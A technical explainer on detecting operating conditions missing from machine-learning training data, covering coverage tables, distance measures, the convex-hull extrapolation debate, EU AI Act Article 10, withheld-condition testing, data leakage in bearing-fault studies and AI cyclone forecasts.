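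Automatic filters can remove an operating condition from the data without anyone noticing. A common filter drops every reading more than three standard deviations from the average. Suppose a plant spends 99% of its time at around 60% load, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the other 1% at 90%. The filter's upper limit is about 78%, so it deletes every high-load record. Comparing the range of each variable before and after cleaning would reveal the loss.

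### Counting records by operating condition

To find the gaps, the engineer first works with the people who run the plant to list the variables that define the operating range. Operators, maintenance staff and production planners know about conditions that the database may not record, such as a change of supplier, a rebuilt pump or a night shift that runs the line more slowly. A variable belongs on the list if it could change the correct output or the sensor readings, even if the model does not take it as an input. For an inspection camera, the list might include the product variant, the age of the lamps and the type of defect. For the dog recogniser, it would include breed or size, pose and background.

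Next, the engineer sets limits for each variable, using equipment ratings, alarm settings and the production plan. If the limits came from the lowest and highest values in the records, the engineer would miss any operating conditions outside that range.

The engineer then divides each range into bands. The equipment should behave similarly within a band, so it helps to put boundaries where the behaviour changes, such as the load at which a second compressor starts. Bands that are too wide hide gaps, and very narrow ones leave most of the table empty. Variables such as feed or machine number are already in categories.

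For example, a plant might run at loads from 40% to 100%, in cold, mild or warm weather, on three feeds called A, B and C. Dividing the load range into four bands gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of load, temperature and feed. The table shows how many hours the plant ran in each combination over a year.

| Load | A, cold | A, mild | A, warm | B, cold | B, mild | B, warm | C, cold | C, mild | C, warm |
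|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–55% | 0 | 310 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 55–70% | 260 | 1,150 | 980 | 380 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 70–85% | 940 | 1,320 | 0 | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85–100% | 610 | 0 | 0 | 290 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking one variable at a time reveals no gaps, because every load band, temperature band and feed has at least 132 hours of data. But as few as four well-chosen combinations of load, temperature and feed could cover every band, and only 14 of the 36 combinations (39%) have any data. The plant ran above 85% load only in cold weather, and all the data on feed C come from warm weather and low or moderate loads.

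Some of the 22 empty combinations may be physically impossible, and the plant's rules may forbid others. The engineer crosses those out and asks the planners how many hours they expect in each of the rest. If next year's plan puts 12% of 8,000 running hours in empty combinations, the model will run for 960 hours in conditions missing from its training data. This share of hours matters more for average accuracy than the share of combinations. A condition that lasts two hours a year can still deserve attention if a wrong output would be dangerous.

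A combination of operating conditions may appear in the data but still be poorly covered. For example, all 900 hours in the top load band could lie between 85% and 88%. Successive readings also resemble each other, so they hold less information than the same number of independent readings. If the correlation between one hour's value and the next is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ for each further hour, then n records are worth about n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.95, a month of 720 hourly records is worth about 18. Counting separate runs as well as hours gives a more realistic measure of coverage.

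With many variables, the full table becomes too large to fill or even to read, so an engineer can instead count the records for each pair of bands from different variables. Ten variables with three bands each have only 405 such pairs. In the 36-combination example, 23 of the 33 pairs have data. Counting pairs shows that feed C has never run in cold weather. It doesn't show the gap at 70–85% load in mild weather on feed B, because any two of those three conditions occur together in the records.

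### Measuring distance from the records

A table of bands can treat 84% and 86% load as different conditions and 86% and 100% as the same one. Distance measures avoid this by scoring how far each planned condition lies from the records. An engineer can calculate the scores for a production plan before approving the model, and the same scores can trigger alarms once the model is running. Most of these measures need the variables on a common scale, so the engineer usually standardises them by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

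The simplest check compares each value with the lowest and highest in the records. It flags a feed rate of 95 tonnes an hour when the highest recorded rate is 80. It misses new combinations of values that are each within range, and gaps within a range, such as 70% load at a plant that has run only near 50% and 90%.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A point x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the records:

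x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

Checking against the hull detects some new combinations but misses others. Suppose the cooling system that ran at high load only in winter has records with water up to 28 °C at loads up to 80%, but only up to 12 °C at loads between 80% and 100%. The hull's edge then runs straight from 28 °C at 80% load to 12 °C at 100%, passing through 20 °C at 90% and 16 °C at 95%. A summer day with 95% load and 26 °C water is outside the hull, but 90% load with 18 °C water is inside, although no record above 80% load has water warmer than 12 °C. The hull also includes the gap between 50% and 90% load in the other plant's data, and a single faulty reading can make it much larger.

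Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a planned condition to the closest record. Using the fifth or tenth closest instead reduces the effect of a stray record. This measure finds gaps in the data as well as new combinations of values, but it gives every variable equal weight, so an extreme value in one variable is hard to detect when there are many. With 200 independent, standardised, normally distributed variables, two records are typically 20 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. If one reading in a new record is five standard deviations from its average, the typical distance from that record to the others is 20.6, an increase smaller than the ordinary variation in distance.

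A density estimate is the sum of bumps, one centred on each record. It approximates p_train(x), the quantity that defines a coverage gap, but the result depends on how wide the engineer makes the bumps. Suppose a plant has records from 40% to 60% load and from 80% to 100%. A bell-shaped bump centred on 60% load, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, falls to about four millionths of its peak height by 70% load, so the gap is obvious. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the bump still has 61% of its peak height there, and the gap nearly disappears. The number of records needed for a reliable estimate grows very quickly with the number of variables.

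Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x is from the average of the records, allowing for the way the variables normally move together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the list of averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised variables a and b with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

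For example, suppose a motor's load and current have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the point is (2, 2) and its Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.1, since D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2. If the load is equally high but the current is two standard deviations below average, the point is (2, −2) and D is about 8.9, since D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. Each value alone is ordinary, because about one normally distributed reading in 20 is that far from its average. When both variables are normal, 99% of records have a D below about 3.0, so (2, 2) is within the familiar conditions and (2, −2) is far outside them. The straight-line distance from the average is 2.8 for both points, so it cannot distinguish them.

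The calculation treats the records as a single cloud around their average. If a plant spends half its time near 50% load and half near 90%, the average is 70%, so a 70% load gets a distance of zero even though the plant has never run there. The measure also has no advantage over ordinary distance when the variables are uncorrelated, because both then give 2.8 for each point.

A small change in a variable that a controller holds steady can produce a very large score. If a reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C around 180 °C, a new set point of 182 °C is ten standard deviations away. The score correctly shows that the records contain nothing about 182 °C, but neither it nor the other measures can show whether the extra 2 °C affects the output, because they use only the inputs. A high score is a reason to test the model or ask a process engineer, and a low score does not guarantee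 a small error.

To decide what counts as a high score, the engineer can score each existing record against the records from other runs. A planned condition that scores higher than 99% of the existing records is unfamiliar relative to the plant's past operation. The engineer leaves out records from the same run because a reading taken a minute earlier would make almost any record look familiar.

### The dispute over the convex hull

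Many researchers call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside, and they expect models to do worse when extrapolating. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any data set of realistic size. They argued that the distinction is therefore of little use for modern models.

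In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In two dimensions, a disc with 90% of another's radius has 81% of its area. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 90% of another's radius has only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of its volume. Nearly every new point is therefore close to the boundary, and the convex hull of a limited sample rarely extends that far.

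Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the existing points tends to zero if the number of existing points stays below 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, which a plant storing one record a second would need more than 350,000 years to collect. These figures are only a guide to the scale, because the theorem describes the limit as d grows.

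Real data may vary in far fewer ways than the number of sensors or pixels suggests, but the number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the data lay in a flat, four-dimensional part of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space did not change the number of points needed. When the data lay along a single winding line, that number grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the line wound.

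Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan draws 12.5% of full power at 50% speed, 16.64% at 55% and 21.6% at 60%. A straight line between the first and last of these points passes through 17.05% at 55% speed. If all the records lie on the curve and none falls between 50% and 60% speed, this curvature puts the point at 55% just below the convex hull of the records. A prediction there counts as extrapolation, even though the speed is halfway between two recorded speeds.

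The researchers also measured real images and found that, in three standard collections, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more dimensions. They then used the internal features of ResNet-18, which computes 512 numbers for each image before classifying it. With 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Because networks classify images outside the hull well, the researchers concluded that being outside it does not indicate poor performance.

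Later papers differ on where test images lie but support the same conclusion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, but that the extent is limited. This suggests that distance from the hull may be more informative than whether an image is inside it. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Most test samples were inside the hull in the compressed space, and better models needed fewer dimensions. Even in that space, being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

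Compression can make points look closer together than they are. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a hypercube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the drawings. An autoencoder might have a similar effect.

Gaps in plant data can still cause harm. The test images in these experiments came from the same distributions as the training images, so they were outside the hull without being unusual. A Great Dane would be unusual for a recogniser trained only on small dogs, because the training distribution contains no Great Danes. In the BREEDS experiment, nearly all the test photographs were presumably outside the hull of the training photographs, whether they showed familiar subtypes or new ones, but accuracy was much lower on the new subtypes. Checking whether a photograph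 was outside the hull would therefore probably not have distinguished the two groups.

The convex hull can still be informative when there are three or four operating variables and thousands of records. It makes sense to apply it to load, temperature and feed rate, but not to 300 raw sensor readings or the pixels of an image.

### The operational design domain

Every coverage check compares the data with an operating range, so someone has to define that range independently of the data. Safety engineers call this range the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers define this domain at the start by describing the system and its environment. The safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe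 enough to use, relies on that definition, and its guarantees no longer hold if the system leaves the domain.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish between the domain, the part of it that the model's data cover, and places within that part where the model is still wrong. Their example is a model that recognises traffic signs, but the distinction also applies to a soft sensor for a dryer whose domain is 50 to 100 tonnes an hour and whose training records cover only 50 to 80.

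| Where the input lies | Traffic signs | Dryer | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe | 110 tonnes an hour | Switch the model off, or extend the domain and collect data for it |
| In the domain, with too few data | A rare sign found in only a few training images | 95 tonnes an hour | Collect data, or shrink the domain |
| Within the data, but the model is wrong | A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | 65 tonnes an hour, if the fitted curve is poor there | Change the model or its training |

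A poor fit at 65 tonnes an hour and a lack of data from 95 have to be fixed separately. An engineer who sees only the overall error cannot tell which of them to work on.

Shrinking the domain is often the cheapest response. The plant with 14 occupied combinations could approve the model for those alone and have operators take over in the rest. It would lose the model's benefit during those hours and would need a reliable way to recognise when it had left the approved conditions. For some gaps there may be no alternative, because some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, as Hodge and colleagues note.

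A fully autonomous car would have to operate under all real-world conditions, which nobody can list in full. A plant's operating conditions are easier to list because its managers choose the loads, feeds and products, although they do not control the weather or how fast equipment wears.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require developers of some systems to look for gaps in their data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. Developers must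 identify gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Their data practices must also cover preparation steps such as cleaning, so deleting data from start-up periods would be subject to review.

Article 10 sets no minimum coverage and prescribes no method for assessing it. A random sample of a year's operation is representative of that year, but may contain only three hours of emergency running. Under the completeness requirement, three hours may be too few if the system is meant to work in emergencies. One way to document the assessment is a table of operating conditions, with a reason beside each combination that has no data.

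Most of the industrial models described so far are unlikely to be high-risk, because the relevant categories depend on whether the system is a safety component. Under the July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Systems used solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that shuts down a gas compressor to prevent an explosion would therefore be a safety component, while a soft sensor that helps operators improve yield normally would not.

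One high-risk category covers critical infrastructure, but a system does not fall into it just by being a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its example of a system in scope is one that uses AI to control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once. Article 10 will apply to this category from 2 December 2027.

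Another category covers regulated products. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI system must be a product covered by the Act's list of product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists lifts, toys and recreational craft among the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. Article 10 applies to these from 2 August 2028, although the Commission may limit some requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection.

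Industrial machinery was originally in the same group, but the 2026 amendment moved it to a part of the list where Article 10 does not apply directly. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, arguing that existing product laws already covered them and a second set of rules would duplicate costs. Under the final text, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on data, to the separate Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

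Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change because the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. Its example is a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind stacked boxes. Manufacturers can voluntarily follow standards written for the AI Act, but the article argues that standards cannot replace legal protection.

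If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply only to systems whose design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

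## Testing on conditions withheld from training

A withheld-condition test measures how well a model works in an operating condition that its training data lack. The engineer picks a condition that the records contain, removes every record of it before training, and tests the model on the removed records. The engineer then restores those records and repeats the process for each of the other conditions, training a new model each time. The full procedure is called leave-one-group-out cross-validation. The BREEDS experiment used the same idea, training networks on some dog breeds and testing them on others.

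### Choosing what to leave out

The records to leave out depend on what will change once the model is in service.

| Expected change | Records to leave out together |
|---|---|
| The company installs the model at another plant | Everything from one site |
| Maintenance crews replace parts | Everything from one physical part |
| The plant introduces a new product | Every batch of one product |
| Production rises | Everything above a certain load |
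| The weather changes over the year | One whole season |
| An inspection camera gets new lamps | Every picture taken under one set of lamps |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a fault classifier may work when a motor from its training data runs at a new load but fail on a different motor.

If production will rise, it also matters which loads the engineer leaves out. The dryer has records from 50 to 80 tonnes an hour and a planned rate of 95. Leaving out the records from 60 to 70 tests the model between feed rates that remain in training, which is usually easier than going beyond them. Leaving out 70 to 80 is closer to the plan, but it tests the model only up to 10 tonnes an hour beyond its training data, while the planned rate is 15 above the highest record.

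The nine small dogs, whose energy needs follow a known formula, show why it matters how far the withheld conditions are from the training data. An engineer could leave out the dogs of 8, 9 and 10 kg, fit each model to the other six, and compare its estimate for the 10 kg dog with the true value of 394 kcal a day.

| Model | Estimate at 10 kg from dogs of 2 to 7 kg (kcal) | Error at 10 kg | Error at 70 kg after fitting all nine dogs |
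|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 414 | 5% too high | 45% too high |
| Quadratic curve | 384 | 2% too low | Impossible value |
| Decision tree | 301 | 23% too low | 77% too low |
| Power law | 394 | None | None |

The test correctly shows that the decision tree cannot extrapolate. But it ranks the quadratic curve above the straight line, even though the quadratic predicts a negative energy need for a Great Dane. A good result at 10 kg is evidence about dogs slightly heavier than those in training, but little evidence about dogs ten times as heavy.

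### Keeping the withheld records out of every step

Withheld records can influence a model even if they are not in its training set. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. Engineers usually rescale each sensor's readings by its average or range, fill in missing values, and select the most informative sensors. If they use all the records for any of these steps, information from the withheld condition gets into the model. This form of data leakage makes test results look better than the model's performance in use.

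A test on a withheld site is too easy if data from that site helped choose the model's sensors. Suppose a company has 300 sensors at each of five sites, and an engineer keeps the 10 that best separate healthy machines from faulty ones across all five. If the engineer then trains a model on four sites and tests it on the fifth, it uses sensors that were chosen partly because they work at the fifth. They may work less well at a sixth site.

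Methods for handling rare faults can also leak withheld data into training. One such method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending pairs of real ones. If an engineer runs it before removing the withheld condition, some of the artificial training examples will be blends of withheld records. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis and remaining machine life, avoids this by applying SMOTE only to the training records. It also calculates the scaling from the training records alone and leaves the test records in their natural proportions.

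Engineers also have to tune a model, which means choosing settings such as the size of a network or how fast it learns, without using data from the withheld condition. Suppose there are four machines, A to D, and an engineer withholds D. The engineer can try each setting by training on two of the other three machines and checking the result on the third, in all three arrangements. The engineer then trains on A, B and C with the best setting and tests once on D. Comparing 20 settings this way takes 61 training runs for machine D, and 244 if each of the four machines is withheld in turn.

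Trying all 20 settings directly on D and reporting the best score saves time, but it tends to understate the error rate. Suppose all 20 models have a true error rate of 10%, and there are 100 test cases from D. If the models make their mistakes independently, the lowest of the 20 measured error rates will be about 5% on average, by chance alone.

After the test, the engineer normally trains the final model on all the conditions, including the withheld ones. The test results are an estimate of how that model will perform in a new condition, not in the ones it was trained on.

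### Averages and small samples

A low average error rate can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases in the conditions that make up 95% of use, and on 40% of cases in all other conditions. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. The model would pass an approval limit of 5%, even though about half of its errors come from a twentieth of the cases. The engineer should therefore report the error rate for each withheld condition and include the worst result alongside the mean.

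The same applies to types of fault. One of the networks that Vieira and colleagues tested had to recognise four kinds of bearing fault. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a signal with the fault gets a higher fault score than a signal without it, averaged 93% over the four kinds. With alarm thresholds set to catch 90% of each kind, the false alarm rate was 7% for faults of the inner ring, 8% for the outer ring, 9% for the balls and 46% for the cage, which keeps the balls apart.

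Results for a single condition often rest on few cases. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the p for which this probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, this gives 9.5%, so a model that passes all 30 trials could still fail almost one time in ten. A useful approximation is 3/n, so it takes about 300 failure-free trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

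This holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty windows of one second each from one recording provide much less information than 30 recordings from different days. In a test of whether the model works on new machines, the sample size is the number of machines. A model that works on all four withheld machines could still, by the same formula, fail on as many as 53% of similar machines.

Small samples can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% on each of ten machines, and an engineer tests it on 40 independent cases from each machine. The chance that at least one machine will show an error rate of 10% or higher is more than three in four. An engineer who finds one poor result among many small groups should therefore collect more cases from that group before looking for a cause.

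### Leakage in bearing-fault studies

Random splits are especially misleading for vibration data. A sensor takes thousands of readings a second, and engineers cut each recording into short windows that serve as separate examples. If a window contains 1,024 readings and a new one starts every 64 readings, neighbouring windows share 94% of their readings. When a random split puts 80% of the windows into training, about 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so the test mostly measures whether the model can recognise near-copies.

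*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* prevents overlap between training and test windows by cutting each recording into continuous stretches, assigning each stretch to either training or testing, and only then making the windows. But Vieira and colleagues argue that windows from the same recording resemble each other even if they don't overlap, and that different recordings of one bearing do too. They distinguish four ways of splitting the data.

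| Split | What training and test data have in common |
|---|---|
| By segment | The same recording, at different moments |
| By repetition | The same bearing and settings, in different recordings |
| By condition | The same bearing, at different loads or speeds |
| By bearing | The same test rig, but different bearings |

Every bearing vibrates slightly differently, and in most of these data sets each bearing is either always healthy or always has the same fault. A model can therefore get the right answer by recognising the bearing, which does not work for bearings it was not trained on.

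The researchers demonstrated the effect with 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three features that weakly indicated a fault and 48 features, one per bearing, that only identified which bearing it came from. The best possible classifier for new bearings averages the three fault features and is right 90.3% of the time. When the test samples came from bearings used in training, the two models they tried, logistic regression and a small decision tree, both scored above this limit, and logistic regression scored higher. With at least four bearings in training, the tree scored higher on new bearings, so an engineer who relied on the first test would have chosen the worse model.

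Leakage is common in published work on bearings. Many studies use recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), and an earlier review that Vieira and colleagues cite found that 40 of 41 such studies had designs that allowed leakage. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues sampled themselves, eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not explain its method. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. In earlier experiments by other groups, a stricter split, usually by bearing, lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to about 40–60%.

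Leakage may not explain all of that drop. Withholding some bearings also leaves fewer for training, which is likely to make the model worse. To separate the two causes, Vieira and colleagues tested the same trained model on new signals from its training bearings and on signals from other bearings, so any difference in the results had to come from the test data. They concluded that leakage does inflate the results. On recordings from Paderborn University, splits by segment and by repetition gave almost 100% accuracy.

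On data from the University of Ottawa, scores on unfamiliar bearings also rose as the researchers trained on more bearings while keeping the total amount of training about the same.

The original Paderborn paper, however, reported 98.3% accuracy with different bearings in training and testing, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

Some data sets do not allow a clean test. The CWRU collection has many faulty bearings but only one healthy set-up, with one bearing at each end of the motor. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any division of the healthy recordings between training and testing leaks information between the two. It therefore uses all the healthy recordings for testing. The model can still learn what the absence of a particular fault looks like,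 because a bearing with a damaged inner ring is also an example of an undamaged outer ring. Vieira and colleagues instead train on the healthy bearing from one end of the motor and test on the one from the other end. Neither method can show how often a model would raise false alarms on healthy bearings in general, because the collection contains only two.

### Deep learning and simpler methods on seven tasks

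Goodarzi and colleagues, whose models did much worse on withheld groups than on random test sets, also compared how well deep neural networks and feature-based methods cope with new conditions. Deep neural networks work directly on the sensor signal. A feature-based method reduces the signal to summary numbers, such as its average or the strength of certain frequencies, and passes the most useful ones to a simple classifier.

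| Task | Groups withheld in turn |
|---|---|
| Type of fault in the CWRU bearings | Four motor loads |
| State of a valve in a hydraulic system | Three levels of cooler performance |
| State of a pressure accumulator in the same system | Three levels of cooler performance |
| Wear of an electromechanical axis | Four devices |
| Damage to a carbon-fibre plate | Four positions of the damage |
| Faults in the Paderborn bearings | Four combinations of working conditions |
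| Concentration of naphthalene in a gas | Three levels of ethanol in the background |

For the feature-based approach, the researchers tried all 70 combinations of seven ways to extract features, five ways to select them and two classifiers. For deep learning, they tried four network designs and let a search program choose the settings, limited to 100 rounds or one hour. They used as many random subsets as there were groups in each task, so testing on random subsets and testing on whole groups left similar amounts of data for training.

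The feature-based methods did better on the withheld groups in four of the seven tasks. That is too close to an even split to show that they are better in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that a deep network will do better. The researchers attribute the result to these tasks usually needing only a few features of the signal. A model limited to a few features is also less likely to learn the peculiarities of one machine, which is why the small decision tree did better on new bearings in Vieira's simulation. The comparison used only one sensor from each data set, and deep networks might gain more from several sensors than feature-based methods would.

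Tests within one task can differ in how far they take a model from its training data. The cooler in the hydraulic system ran at 3%, 20% or 100% performance. When the researchers withheld 20%, they tested the model between two training conditions, and when they withheld 3% or 100%, they tested it outside the training range. Averaging the three results combines an easier kind of test with a harder one.

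For both sets of bearings, the researchers withheld a load or a working condition, so the same bearings appeared in training and testing. By Vieira's standard, this is data leakage. A plant might well use a model on the same machine at a new load, but it does not normally have labelled recordings of faults that its current bearings have not yet developed. When such a fault appears, the model has to recognise it from recordings of other bearings.

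### Changes of speed and load in a gearbox

Some changes in operating conditions affect a model far more than others. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared changes of speed with changes of load on a gearbox driven by a 2.2 kW motor. The researchers expected speed to matter more, because changing it moves the signs of a fault to different frequencies, while changing the load mainly makes the vibration stronger or weaker. For example, a gear with a broken tooth knocks once per turn, which is 33 times a second at 2,000 revolutions per minute and 25 times a second at 1,500.

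In the speed experiment, the training data covered a healthy gearbox and three kinds of fault, all at steady speeds of 2,000 or 1,500 revolutions per minute and a fixed load of 20 newton-metres. In the test, the gearbox changed from the higher speed to the lower one and back, and a fault appeared during the run. The load experiment had the same design, with loads of 20 and 15 newton-metres at a fixed 1,000 revolutions per minute.

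The network was trained to find features that stay the same across operating conditions. With a broken tooth and changing speed, it was right 80% of the time on average. Keeping its feature layers but replacing its final classifier with a simpler one, fitted separately, raised this to 95%. With changing load, both versions were right 100% of the time.

The speed and the load each fell by a quarter, so an engineer who looked only at the percentage change would have expected the two tests to be equally hard. The comparison is imperfect because the load experiment also ran at a lower speed, but it still supports giving speed more weight than load when choosing which conditions to test on a gearbox.

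This was a mild test, because both speeds and both loads were in the training data, only the transitions between them were missing, and all the recordings came from one test rig. The 100% result therefore does not show that the network would work at a load of 30 newton-metres or on another gearbox. The 80% result is more informative, because it shows that even a short transition between two speeds in the training data can cause errors.

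### Removing the strongest cyclones

Unlike many industrial data sets, weather records are large enough to leave plenty of training data after a whole range of conditions is removed. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses them for one of the clearest experiments of this kind on a physical system. The experiment uses FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days.

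The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather, and covered 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five versions of the data, and from three of them they removed every moment at which the pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics or in one tropical ocean basin. Pressures below this limit roughly correspond to storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale.

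| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same as with complete data |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere (also a quarter of the data) | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific only | Partly successful for Western Pacific storms |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful for North Atlantic storms |

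The researchers trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights, and tested all 25 on storms from 2018 to 2023. Twenty of these storms had a central pressure below 970 hPa, which they counted as Category 5.

The networks trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the predicted pressure fell for about a day and then levelled off, barely going below 980 hPa. When it began with the storm already strong, the networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day, all 255 forecasts from these networks stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on complete data went below 970 hPa. The forecasts that were too weak showed no sign of being unreliable, so a forecaster would have expected a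 moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed had as little training data as those trained without strong cyclones, but their data included strong cyclones. Their forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on the complete data. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the forecasts got worse because there was less training data. The comparison serves the same purpose as Vieira's test of a single model on two sets of bearings.

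Ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did.

Judged by pressure alone, the test storms were not outside the training data. Storms outside the tropics often reach pressures below 988 hPa, and those storms stayed in every network's training data, so a check on the range of pressures would have found no gap. But they get their energy differently from tropical cyclones, and their winds relate to pressure differently. The networks did not transfer what they had learned from them to tropical cyclones.

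Networks did better when strong cyclones were withheld from only one basin. Those trained without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on complete data. Those trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also predicted that the Atlantic storms would intensify. This surprised the researchers because the inputs indirectly contain the location, so a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places. However, the training data still included strong storms from other basins and weaker storms from the withheld basin, and cyclones in the two basins work in much the same way.

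This suggests that a manufacturer's records of a fault at one site may help a model recognise the same fault at another, if the machines behave similarly. It is not evidence that records of mild faults are enough for a model to recognise severe ones.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. One reason was training time. Each run took about a week on four processors, so all 25 would take almost six months on a single four-processor machine. They could not save time by starting from an existing network, because its training data would have included the strong cyclones.

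### Newer weather models

More recent models do well on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. Each model produces about 50 possible forecasts, so users can see how uncertain the prediction is.

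The AI models predicted the paths of most storms more accurately than the physics-based system did. Of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, FGN was more accurate on about 90% and GenCast on 78%. For the earlier years, GenCast was more accurate on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

FGN and GenCast were less successful at predicting cyclone strength. In 2025, both predicted peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate range, while the physics-based forecasts stayed closer to the reference data. The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Both models reproduced the link between wind and pressure quite well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. The researchers concluded that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond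 typical weather.

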